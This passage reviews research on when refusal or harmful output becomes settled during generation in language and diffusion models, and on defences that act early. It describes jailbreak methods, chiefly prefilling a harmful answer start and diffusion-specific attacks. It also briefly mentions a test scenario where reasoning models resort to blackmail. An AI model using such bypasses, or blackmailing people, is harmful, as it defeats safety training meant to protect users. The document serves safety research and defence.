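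Real networks return only approximately to a training picture, so the result also depends on how close a path must come to count as a return. In a model that had fully memorized 512 portraits, 87% of paths stayed near their training picture through 100 cycles when "near" meant within a tenth of the distance to the closest other picture. With half that tolerance, only 2.8% did.

Stability also doesn't prove copying. Early in one model's training on small colour photographs, about half of the paths settled into stripes, nearly uniform colours or other states that matched no single training picture. This share fell to about 1% with further training.

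These escapes don't contradict the definition of a memorization basin, which covers only the disturbances permitted in the remaining steps of a single run. Adding fresh noise to a finished picture returns it to an earlier stage of generation, so a copy can be irreversible within one run and still disappear if someone feeds the picture back into the model.

### Applying the definition to other content

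The same definition would work for nudity, violence or a painter's style, with a different rule for which finished pictures count. That rule would be harder to write because there is no original to compare the picture with. Any claim that the outcome is irreversible would again apply only to a particular sampler and a particular limit on how strongly one may intervene.

The outcome also depends on how well a change is aimed, not only on its strength. For copied portraits, chosen disturbances worked far better than random ones of the same size. The suppression experiments each applied a fixed method, so a failure at a given step doesn't rule out success with a better-aimed change of the same size. Regenerating an output many times from the same point is closer to testing random disturbances, so it can show that content is settled but not that a deliberate correction would come too late.

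## Refusal in the first tokens and first denoising steps of text models

In text, refusals are easier to recognise than harmful content because most open with one of a few stock phrases. Researchers can therefore measure when a refusal appears and test what happens if they insert one. In language models that write from start to end, refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens. Masked diffusion language models help show whether those tokens matter because the model generates them first or because they are at the start of the text.

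### The first few tokens

A base model has only learned to continue text, so developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

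A model needs little safety training to continue a refusal once it has begun. Qi and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. When they started it with only "I apologize", about 14% of each model's replies were harmful. The models could continue the refusals because ordinary text contains enough examples to learn from.

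To locate the effect of training, they compared trained models with their base versions one token at a time. They gave both versions the same harmful request and the same harmful answer up to some position, then measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / b)

Here p and b are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model, respectively, give a token. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal or continue an answer. If the trained model gives the refusal a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is 2.91. If the trained model gives it 6% instead, the divergence is 0.001.

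In both model families, the trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model therefore predicts the next token much as the base model does. Attacks that supply the start of the reply exploit this. When given enough harmful tokens, the trained models continued the harmful answer more than half the time.

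A low divergence at every later token does not rule out recovery. Suppose the trained model has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse at each token, and the base model has a 0.01% chance. The divergence is only about 0.04 per token, yet 95% of the trained model's replies would break off within 300 tokens. To show that a harmful reply is settled, researchers therefore also need to let the model continue.

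### Why training stays near the beginning

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training data. In supervised training, a model imitates example replies, and people rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it generates itself. Once almost all of these begin with a refusal, training rarely penalises what follows a harmful opening.

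The usual training rule also acts more strongly on the opening of a refusal than on the rest. At each position, it raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%, and each later token 90% once the refusal has begun, this factor is 0.95 for the first token and 0.10 for each later one.

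*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem about a similar effect. After the first update, predictions at late positions remain close to the base model's, which keeps the next update small there too, and this repeats with each further update. As a remedy, the paper proposes training that interrupts harmful continuations at arbitrarily late positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives the more general explanation that early tokens receive a training signal from many positions because they influence all later predictions, while late tokens receive much less. But this applies to everything a language model learns, including skills that need long replies, so it can't explain on its own why refusal is so shallow.

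A defence can also use this shallowness. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals in a sample of 50 harmful requests began with "I", and 96% with "I cannot fulfill". Their method collects the first tokens of a model's refusals and draws the first token of every new reply from that collection, then lets the model write the rest as usual. They report that this substantially reduced harmful replies to eight kinds of attack while keeping four models useful on harmless requests.

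The method does little damage, probably because a helpful reply can also begin with "I". The word favours a refusal only when it follows a harmful request. Someone who saw only that first word could not tell whether the reply would be a refusal, even if nearly every continuation from it would be one.

### Recovering from a bad start

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training on replies that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. This training increased the divergence from the base model at later positions and often made the model more robust against common attacks, in line with the two-mode theory of refusals.

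Later tests suggest that recovery training protects less as the harmful answer gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, then looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, recovery-trained models refused only about 40% of the time. Recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Without recovery training, it refused at most 1.3% of the time, so harmful continuation was settled, at least for the next 50 tokens. The test would miss a model that recovered later.

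In a chat model, a fixed group of tokens called the assistant header marks where the model's turn begins. Inserting the header again partway through a harmful answer often made the model refuse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusal training, which repeatedly teaches the model to refuse immediately after the header. The repeated header recreates that situation, except that the input now includes the harmful text.

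Their procedure pauses the reply at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy. It adds the header to the copy and generates up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, it shows the refusal and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original. Without the header, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time even after 500. Harmful text that is settled under ordinary decoding can therefore still be reversed by adding a few marker tokens.

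Zhang and colleagues found that hidden states from harmful and harmless conversations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overlapped at the start of the reply. As the reply grew, the two groups separated at an inserted header but became more mixed at the last ordinary token. Across several model families, a simple probe on the header states correctly classified more than 99.5% of validation examples taken from points throughout the first 500 tokens.

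This probe can replace the 20-token trial, and worked better than the trial on models that often failed to refuse after the header was inserted. In a version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe recognised nearly all the harmful answers although the model seldom produced a refusal. With the probe, the defence caught nearly 100% of harmful answers up to 2,500 tokens long and rarely flagged harmless ones. Most of these long answers came from another model that the researchers had trained to be harmful, so the text may have been easier to recognise than what each model would write itself. However, the method also cut success rates from over 50% to below 3% for several attacks that change only the prompt.

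A model can also postpone the decision to refuse or comply beyond the first tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a token that records its decision, and only then the reply. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards. Overwriting that token makes the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The most sensitive point can therefore come well after the first token if a model is trained to write an assessment before the reply, much as in a reasoning model.

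### Separating time from position

When a model writes in order, the first tokens it generates are also the first tokens of the reply. A masked diffusion language model can settle the last word of a reply in the first denoising step, so researchers can vary when a token is generated separately from where it appears in the reply.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, adapted the KL measurement to LLaDA. They revealed base-model answers to 150 harmful requests one token at a time, in three orders: left to right, most confident first, and random. At each step, they compared the trained and base models' predictions for the position about to be filled. In all three orders, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and quickly fell. In the random order, the first positions filled could be anywhere in the answer, so the high divergence was not tied to the beginning of the text.

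This measurement still can't separate the effect of time from the effect of content, because every step also adds harmful text to the input. The divergence may fall because the visible text makes a harmful continuation increasingly likely, not because a certain number of steps have passed.

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured when and where refusals appear in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. When the trained models refused, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps, at positions in the first 2% to 8% of the reply.

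To separate the two, Wang and colleagues put a short refusal at different places in an otherwise blank 128-token reply before denoising began. They used base models, which otherwise comply with most of the harmful requests.

| Place of the refusal in the reply | Attack success, LLaDA-8B base | Attack success, Dream-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal inserted | 86.26% | 66.45% |
| 1% | 7.67% | 10.86% |
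| 12.5% | 16.61% | 24.60% |
| 25% | 35.14% | 35.78% |
| 50% | 35.46% | 48.56% |
| 75% | 41.85% | 60.38% |

Inserting a refusal three quarters of the way through the text still halved the attack success rate for LLaDA, but lowered it by only about six percentage points for Dream. A refusal set early in generation can therefore influence the text before it, but it works much better at the start of the text. These results may exaggerate the effect, because the text that the safety classifier judged included the inserted refusal.

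A second experiment used 100 harmful requests, some of them with an attack designed for diffusion models, and varied the step at which the program intervened. At that step, the program checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any blank position and, if so, committed that word immediately. For the base models, intervening in the earliest steps reduced attack success, but with interventions after step 8 the rate gradually returned to its usual level. For the trained models, the benefit lasted somewhat longer and disappeared around steps 16 to 32.

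Wang and colleagues call this sensitivity to early commitments "shallow-step alignment". But the later interventions may also have happened less often, because the program changed nothing if neither refusal word was the leading prediction at the chosen step. Attack success could therefore have risen because a late refusal no longer worked, or because there was no refusal word left to commit.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *DiffuGuard* by forcing the word into the text whatever the model predicts. They set the first position of LLaDA's reply to "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of a 64-step run. Attack success fell more the earlier they did this, which is evidence that the word does lose influence over time. Although its position was fixed, a word inserted later had to overcome more committed text, which amounted to half the reply by step 32.

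### Refusals that appear but are not committed

Wang and colleagues also examined why trained models sometimes fail to refuse. Because the program discards most predictions at each step, a refusal word can be the most likely prediction at one step and be gone at the next without entering the text.

They counted a refusal signal whenever a word from a prepared list of refusal words was the most likely prediction at any of the first 16 positions of the reply. They measured separately whether the model committed that word. Persistence is the longest unbroken run of steps before commitment in which the total probability of the listed words stays above a small threshold.

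| Model and outcome | Contained a refusal signal | Committed a refusal token | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

The large difference in commitment is unsurprising, because most safe replies are refusals. The difference in persistence is more informative, because it concerns the steps before commitment. In safe runs, the refusal signal typically lasted about 20 steps before the program fixed the word, so a refusal can be read from the model's predictions well before it appears in the committed text.

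The 98% figure probably overstates how often an unsafe run came close to refusing. Wang and colleagues built the list from words that safety training had made more likely near the start of replies to harmful requests, then removed words that were also common in answers to programming tasks. LLaDA's ten strongest words still include "but", "information" and "provide", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. The threshold for persistence is also low, a total probability of about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream. An unsafe run with a refusal signal may therefore have had only a remote chance of ending in a refusal.

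Their remedy, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, tries to keep a refusal before it fades. It examines only the first eight steps and the first eight positions. The program commits a refusal word if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

- the total probability of refusal words exceeds the threshold;
- it exceeds the probability of words typical of compliance by at least 0.001;
- a refusal word is among the ten leading predictions for that position.

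It commits at most two such words per reply, and the model needs no retraining.

The results were mixed. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, attack success fell from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% for Dream. With an attack designed for diffusion models, it fell from 40.5% to 34% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.75% for Dream. LLaDA became slightly less safe on another collection, StrongREJECT, rising from 1.28% to 1.60%. Accuracy on mathematics and news classification hardly changed. Most of LLaDA's harmful replies to the harder requests therefore remained, although nearly all unsafe runs had shown a refusal signal by the paper's measure.

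The tests of individual settings are too small to show which parts of the rule matter. On a set of 100 requests, 8% of attacks succeeded without the method and 6% with its standard settings. The rate was 5% when the method could act only in the first two or four steps, and 8% when it could act for 16 or 64. The longer versions could make the same early commitments as the standard one, so their higher rate must come from chance or from harm done by later commitments, but a difference of two or three replies is too small to tell which.

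### Harm becomes visible later than refusal

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, measured harm instead of refusal and found the opposite timing. They generated LLaDA's replies in blocks of 32 tokens and studied the first block. For each token, they calculated how closely its hidden state matched a direction associated with harmful content. The match was weak early in denoising, stronger in the middle and strongest near the end.

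The two findings are compatible because a refusal can be recognized from a few predictable words, while the harm in an answer depends on its details. Suppose a model has committed a title and the numbers of a list but none of the instructions. If 96 of 100 continuations fill the list with dangerous advice, the unsafe outcome is settled even though every visible word is harmless. A detector that looks only for harmful content would find little at this point, but one that also uses the request and the absence of a refusal might already predict the outcome.

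This example is invented. None of these experiments directly measured when the result is settled in masked diffusion models, which would require regenerating many replies from the same partial text. Inserting a refusal shows how strongly one word influences the result, but the result might have remained open without the insertion.

Lee and colleagues also tracked tokens whose harm score was above the normal range when the program committed them. Ordinary denoising keeps committed tokens, so only their hidden states could change afterward. In successful attacks, 80% of these tokens still scored above the normal range after 32 steps and 72% after 96 steps. In failed attacks, the figures were 64% and 60%. High scores therefore often persist even in replies that end safely, so their persistence alone is a poor sign that the outcome is settled.

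Because the risk changes over time, their defence adjusts its strength at every step. It measures how harmful the current state appears and pushes the hidden states at blank positions towards a refusal. The push is zero until the harm score passes a threshold, then grows with the score up to a maximum. If a small probe classifies the committed text as unsafe after the first block, the program blanks out the block and 80% of the prompt, then fills the blanks in again with the same adjustable push.

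The researchers tested how the timing of the check affected an attack that supplies text in advance. The attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when they checked after 25% of the run and 76% of the time when they waited until the end. Most of this increase had occurred by the 75% mark. (The caption names Dream as the model, but the paper gives the same 59.3% for LLaDA elsewhere.) Later checks have more evidence, but their corrections have less effect, as with the images that Concept Corrector checked during denoising. The weaker effect of late checks may depend partly on what the program erases. If a late check also blanks out only the first block, harmful text in later blocks remains.

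Checking after every block, rather than once early on, lowered attack success from 59.3% to 52.6%, so later checks could catch or correct some replies that the single check missed. Compared with no defence, checking every block increased computation by 39.4%, while a single check increased it by 19.5%.

### Erasing committed tokens

A masked diffusion model can revise committed text by blanking it out, which ordinary autoregressive decoding doesn't allow, but the remaining text can still lead it to the same answer. In Lee and colleagues' tests on LLaDA, the attack with supplied text succeeded 85.5% of the time with no defence, 82.0% when the defence didn't erase part of the prompt, and 63.4% with the full defence. Erasing the prompt also removes information about what the user asked, and increasing the share erased from 60% to 100% raised refusals of harmless requests from 13.2% to 17.0%.

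The full defence cut average attack success over three kinds of attack from 41.4% to 22.7% on LLaDA, but only from 18.5% to 17.3% on Dream. A correction that works on one masked diffusion model may therefore do little on another, even if both fill in blanks in a similar way.

DiffuGuard combines erasure with an earlier intervention. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident predictions can discard a refusal word in favour of a slightly more confident harmful one, so they add randomness to the choice:

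selection score = (1 − α) × confidence + α × random number

α is largest in the first step and falls evenly to zero by the last. This gives a refusal more chance early on and protects text quality later. After the first block, the program compares the model's hidden state for the full prompt with its state for the harmful request alone. If the two differ too much, it blanks out some of the block's tokens and regenerates them, forbidding the previous token at each position.

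The randomness and the erasure step help against different attacks. On LLaDA, the randomness lowered attack success on a set of disguised requests from 23.95% to 21.00%, while erasure had no effect. Against an attack with supplied text, erasure alone lowered the success rate from 98.65% to 51.92%, while the randomness alone lowered it only to 98.08%. The randomness also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 74.68% to 71.65%. A practical weakness of erasure is that it assumes a defender can separate the original harmful request from whatever an attacker has added.

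Later results make DiffuGuard's overall benefit uncertain. Li and colleagues reported that it reduced average attack success on Dream from 34.85% to 7.57%. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, it raised average attack success on the same model from 18.5% to 42.2%, although it helped on LLaDA. The two papers used different attacks and judges, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the opposite results on Dream suggest that the method's effect depends on the setting.

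### Guidance in the early steps

Early intervention does not have to produce a refusal. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, steer predictions away from a collection of unsafe texts during roughly the first 30% of a 64-step run. In simplified form, the rule is

new prediction = ordinary prediction + β × (ordinary prediction − unsafe prediction)

The unsafe prediction is an average of the collected texts, with more weight on those that resemble the current partial reply. The strength β also grows with that resemblance.

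The benefit depended strongly on the attack. On trained LLaDA, the method reduced the success rate of one attack that exploits parallel generation from 45.6% to 29.6%, but reduced another's only from 59.5% to 57.4%. Yusuf and colleagues conclude that the method works best against attacks whose success depends on early commitments. These figures come from the settings that performed best on the test, so they may somewhat overstate the benefit.

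With guidance, LLaDA's refusal rate on disguised harmful requests without a further attack fell from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the share of harmful replies barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. Most replies were therefore safe without being refusals, according to the classifier. A missing refusal is not enough to predict harm in such a system, and a defence that looks only for refusal words would misjudge it. The researchers also warn that their automatic judges may be sensitive to the style of the output.

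Later steps mattered more for copied training text. Yusuf and colleagues gave a smaller diffusion model the first 90% of a training passage and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. Continuing the guidance through three quarters of the run reduced copying more than stopping it halfway, while the step at which it started made almost no difference. The model has to fill in a passage's specific words one after another, so avoiding a copied opening may not prevent copying further on.

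### Training for every step

*A2D* extends recovery training to text generated in any order. Jeung and colleagues take harmful answers, blank out a random share of their tokens and train the model to put an end-of-text marker in every blank. The share varies from almost none to nearly all, so training covers both early and late stages of generation. They also train the model to fill in safe replies normally, including those to harmful requests.

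After this training, the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the run in all three orders. The average success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 60.2% to 6.8% on LLaDA and from 40.2% to 2.8% on Dream. Training LLaDA on ordinary refusals to the same harmful requests reduced the average only to 51.5%. The comparison supports training on partial harmful answers, although the two methods also differ in how they teach the model to stop.

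The method also allows an early check, for which Jeung and colleagues use the probability of the end marker at the first blank position in the first step. When they ended the reply if this probability exceeded 0.9, refusals were six times faster, and the model wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless requests that only look dangerous. For requests that look harmless at first, the probability can rise later, when harmful text begins to appear, and a monitor could use that rise to end the reply partway.

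Strong protection at later steps did not always make the model refuse more harmless requests. On 70 long prompts that seem harmful but are safe, the share LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1% after the training, while the share the related LLaDA-1.5 answered rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Dream answered only 14.3% before the training and 12.9% after, so its low attack success comes with many refusals of safe requests.

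## Resampling from partial reasoning to find where refusal is decided

For models that write in order, researchers can regenerate the rest of a partial text many times to test directly whether an outcome is already settled. Two studies of refusal in reasoning models use versions of this method and seem to disagree. One found prompts for which the chain of thought determines whether the model refuses, while the other found that most of the reasoning makes little difference. Much of the disagreement comes from which prompts each study chose and how it continued the partial text.

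### Single tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed an early version of the method for GPT-3.5. They looked for forking tokens, which are single tokens whose replacement by another likely token changes the final answer. The model first wrote one answer. At each position in it, the researchers tried up to ten tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, which gave a distribution of answers at every position. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where this distribution changed abruptly.

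In one example, the model had to identify an actress. The right answer remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote another actress's name, and from then on the continuations converged on the wrong answer. In an arithmetic problem, the result depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis for an unnecessary detail.

At least one jump occurred in 63% of answers to puzzles about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions and 27% of answers to school mathematics problems, but in no answers about coin flips. With only 30 questions per task, a figure such as 43% could be off by 18 percentage points either way.

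Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a complete answer is to avoid every token that would strongly change the distribution. If h is the total probability of such tokens at one position, this chance is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

The average ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on the task. Even small risks add up over a long answer. The estimates may be noisy because the method weights each continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. A few very likely ones can therefore dominate the result.

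The analysis took about a million tokens per answer, and none of the tasks involved refusals. Resampling after each sentence uses fewer tokens, but the model often rewrites a removed sentence in nearly the same words. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore counts only replacements that differ in meaning. The removed content can still return later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, in *Thought Branches* (2025), kept resampling until it stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They studied a test scenario in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A model's stated motives are therefore a poor guide to where its decision was settled.

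### What fixing the chain of thought changes

Yamaguchi and colleagues first compared the variation among all replies to a prompt with the variation among replies that also shared a chain of thought. For this comparison, they added 500 borderline requests to their 1,946 prompts. A language model scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. For each prompt, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores over all 25 replies and over the five replies from each chain.

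| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this decrease could come from sample size, because five replies are more likely than 25 to miss a rare outcome. Suppose every reply to a prompt has a 5% chance of full compliance, regardless of the chain. The average standard deviation would then be about 0.18 with 25 replies and 0.09 with five. So the decrease in the two DeepSeek models could occur even if the chain had no influence. The 93% decrease in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to be explained this way.

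The individual prompts provide stronger evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across all replies but at most 0.03, on average, within a chain. If each reply scores 0 or 1, a prompt qualifies only if the replies within each of its five chains all agree and at least two chains lead to each outcome. If the chain had no influence, fewer than one prompt in a million would qualify, but the researchers found at least 32 for each model. For these prompts, the outcome was decided during the reasoning.

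### Settled after one sentence, or gradually

To find where the outcome settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these prompts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They kept only the prompt, then the prompt and the first sentence of reasoning, then the first two sentences, and so on. From each point, they generated the rest of the reasoning and the reply ten times. In the DeepSeek model, the variation in outcome dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it decreased gradually over the whole chain.

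They then tested opening sentences from the DeepSeek model's own reasoning, with 15 continuations each. For one harmful request, five openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.07, 0.98, 0.00, 0.87 and 0.18. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same openings led to averages of 0.15, 1.00, 0.13, 1.00 and 0.58. Both models learned to reason by imitating text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the models inherited these associations from it.

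The opening sentence did not always settle the outcome. Of the 28 openings to six requests for which the paper lists results, only 16 led to an average within 0.1 of either end of the scale in the Llama-based model. One opening had an average of 0.48, so the outcome was still almost evenly balanced.

The difference between the two models may come from their training. GPT-OSS-20B's developers trained it to reason about written safety policies and rewarded safe behaviour, while the DeepSeek model only imitated examples. The DeepSeek model may have learned to write text that looks like deliberation but has little effect. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

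Altering hidden states weakened refusals less reliably in these reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the chain of thought helps to stabilise refusals in a distilled 8B model.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues looked for signs of the outcome before any reasoning was visible. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly written to get past safety training, and several thousand harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous. Each model answered every prompt once, and four safety classifiers voted on whether the reply was a refusal.

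Their probe uses the last layer's hidden state at the first reasoning token. They reduced this vector to its first 100 principal components and fitted a logistic regression to predict the probability of refusal. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies, of 76% to 88%. A probe that received only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and became strong only near its end.

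The hidden state at the first reasoning token depends only on the prompt and that token, so a probe on that state must give the same score to any two chains that share both, even if one leads to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer. The five openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues compared all start with the same word, so a first-token probe could not tell them apart. Such a probe can predict outcomes well across thousands of prompts because most prompts usually lead to the same outcome each time they are sampled, but it can still fail on the prompts where the reasoning matters most.

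Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart refusals and compliant replies are at later points in the reasoning:

separation = squared distance between the two groups' average hidden states / variation within the groups

The separation was high at the first token, decreased in the middle and increased again near the end. Hidden states in the middle also reflect the subject of the current sentence, which varies a good deal between prompts, so the decrease does not mean that the outcome became undecided again.

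### How much the later reasoning changes

In a separate experiment, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains for each prompt and cut them at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length. They sampled eight final answers from each cut. The average variance, scaled so that a fair coin's true variance is 1, was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut in all four models and fell further with longer prefixes. They conclude that later reasoning mostly continues in a direction set near the start.

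However, cutting the chain made the model answer without finishing its reasoning. Stable answers at the 20% cut show what the model would do if interrupted there, but more reasoning could still lead it to a different answer. The variance also does not indicate which outcome is more likely, so it would not show a complete switch from compliance at the 20% cut to refusal at the end.

They also generated 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, which gives a better idea of how often the outcome changes. Reasoning changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, but it didn't make any model better on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both types, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Making the models reason beyond their natural stopping point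 changed little.

Ri and colleagues then examined text that looks like deliberation. For 500 prompts with four chains each, three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one swing between refusal and compliance. The researchers cut each of these chains before and after the swing and generated 100 final answers from each point.

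About 74% of the swings occurred when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of all swings caused no statistically significant change. Some of these may still have had a modest effect, because a test with 100 answers on each side can miss a change of up to about 14 percentage points when the outcome is evenly balanced. Of the significant changes, 87% to 98% went in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur in the text, but rarely.

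The 74% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the outcome was settled at other sentences. If it was settled at about three quarters of all points in the reasoning, swings are no more common after settlement than before it. The prompt alone may have settled many of these outcomes, which would have left little for a swing to change, however early it came.

### How the two results fit together

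Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts per model for which the outcome was uncertain from the prompt alone but settled once the reasoning chain was given. The variation in outcomes therefore had to start high and end low, and the experiment shows only where it decreased. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, including many whose outcome was clear from the start.

Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B appear in both studies, which allows a rough check. For scores between 0 and 1, the variance on Ri and colleagues' scale can't exceed twice the standard deviation. The standard deviations in the table above therefore limit the average variance on those prompts before any reasoning to about 0.21 for Qwen3-8B and 0.09 for GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues used different, harder prompts, so their starting values may have been higher. Still, a low average at the 20% cut does not by itself show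 that the first fifth of the reasoning settled anything, because the average may have been low before the reasoning began.

The average can also hide a few prompts for which refusal stays undecided until late in the reasoning. If only a small share of prompts behaved like the ones Yamaguchi and colleagues selected for GPT-OSS-20B, the gradual decrease on those prompts would barely show in the average.

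The shortest cut Ri and colleagues tested was 20%, so their results can't show where in the first fifth an outcome settles. In a chain of 30 sentences, that cut would come after the sixth sentence, but some DeepSeek outcomes settled after the first. A better test would use several cuts in the first fifth, regenerate the remaining reasoning as well as the reply, and report results separately for prompts whose outcome was undecided at the start.

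### Reminders at the start of the reasoning

If early sentences can settle the outcome, adding a few words at the start of the reasoning might prevent many harmful answers. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made two distilled DeepSeek models begin their reasoning with a single safety-related word. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. Openings of two to eight tokens were not consistently better than the single word.

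They explain this by comparing each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same family. While the two models read a harmful prompt, their hidden states are partly similar along the direction associated with refusal. At the first generated token, the refusal signal drops in the reasoning model but stays strong in the chat model. However, the reasoning model with the larger increase in this gap didn't give more unsafe answers. By their measure, the gap widened by 189% in the 8B model and by only 20% in the 7B model, which gave more unsafe answers.

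Yang and colleagues also trained a special token to replace the word. Training changes only this token's vector, which has 4,096 numbers in the 8B model. Placed just before the reasoning, the token reduced unsafe answers in that model to 2.2%. A token trained for the beginning of the prompt left them at 41.9%, no better than having no token. On a test of harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model.

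A program can also add a reminder only after the reasoning becomes unsafe. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models that reason about images and text. A safety classifier scores each reasoning step as the model writes it. If the score is too low, the program rejects the step, inserts a short reminder to think safely, and has the model write the step again. The average attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%.

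One experiment limited corrections to the first few reasoning steps in three combinations of model and attack. Attack success dropped sharply when the limit was between one and three steps, and higher limits reduced it little further. Because every version could make corrections from the first step, the experiment shows that early corrections are often enough, but not whether corrections that start later would fail.

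Ghosal and colleagues also tried to find a safe next step without the reminder. They generated up to 20 ordinary candidates, but even the best safety score stayed below the threshold. With the reminder, two candidates were enough to reach it. The unsafe direction was therefore close to settled under ordinary sampling, but a few added words could still reverse it. Accuracy on visual mathematics fell only slightly from 63.5%, but this test doesn't measure whether the method makes the models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

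### Timing a reminder by the model's confidence

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, time the reminder without a separate safety classifier. Their method, SafeRemind, uses the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of p × ln p)

The entropy is low when the model is confident. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% has an entropy of about 0.5. SafeRemind checks the entropy at the end of each line of reasoning and inserts a reminder if it is below 0.5, usually only once per reply.

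Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model is committing to a course. Their evidence is that entropy averaged 1.30 before sentences questioning the model's own reasoning and 1.45 to 1.55 before other kinds of sentence. This is weak support, since the difference is small and SafeRemind's threshold is far below all of these averages. Entropy also measures uncertainty about the next token, not the outcome, so the next word of a stock phrase can be almost certain while the eventual reply is still open. Resampling from the points where SafeRemind acts would show whether the outcome is settled there.

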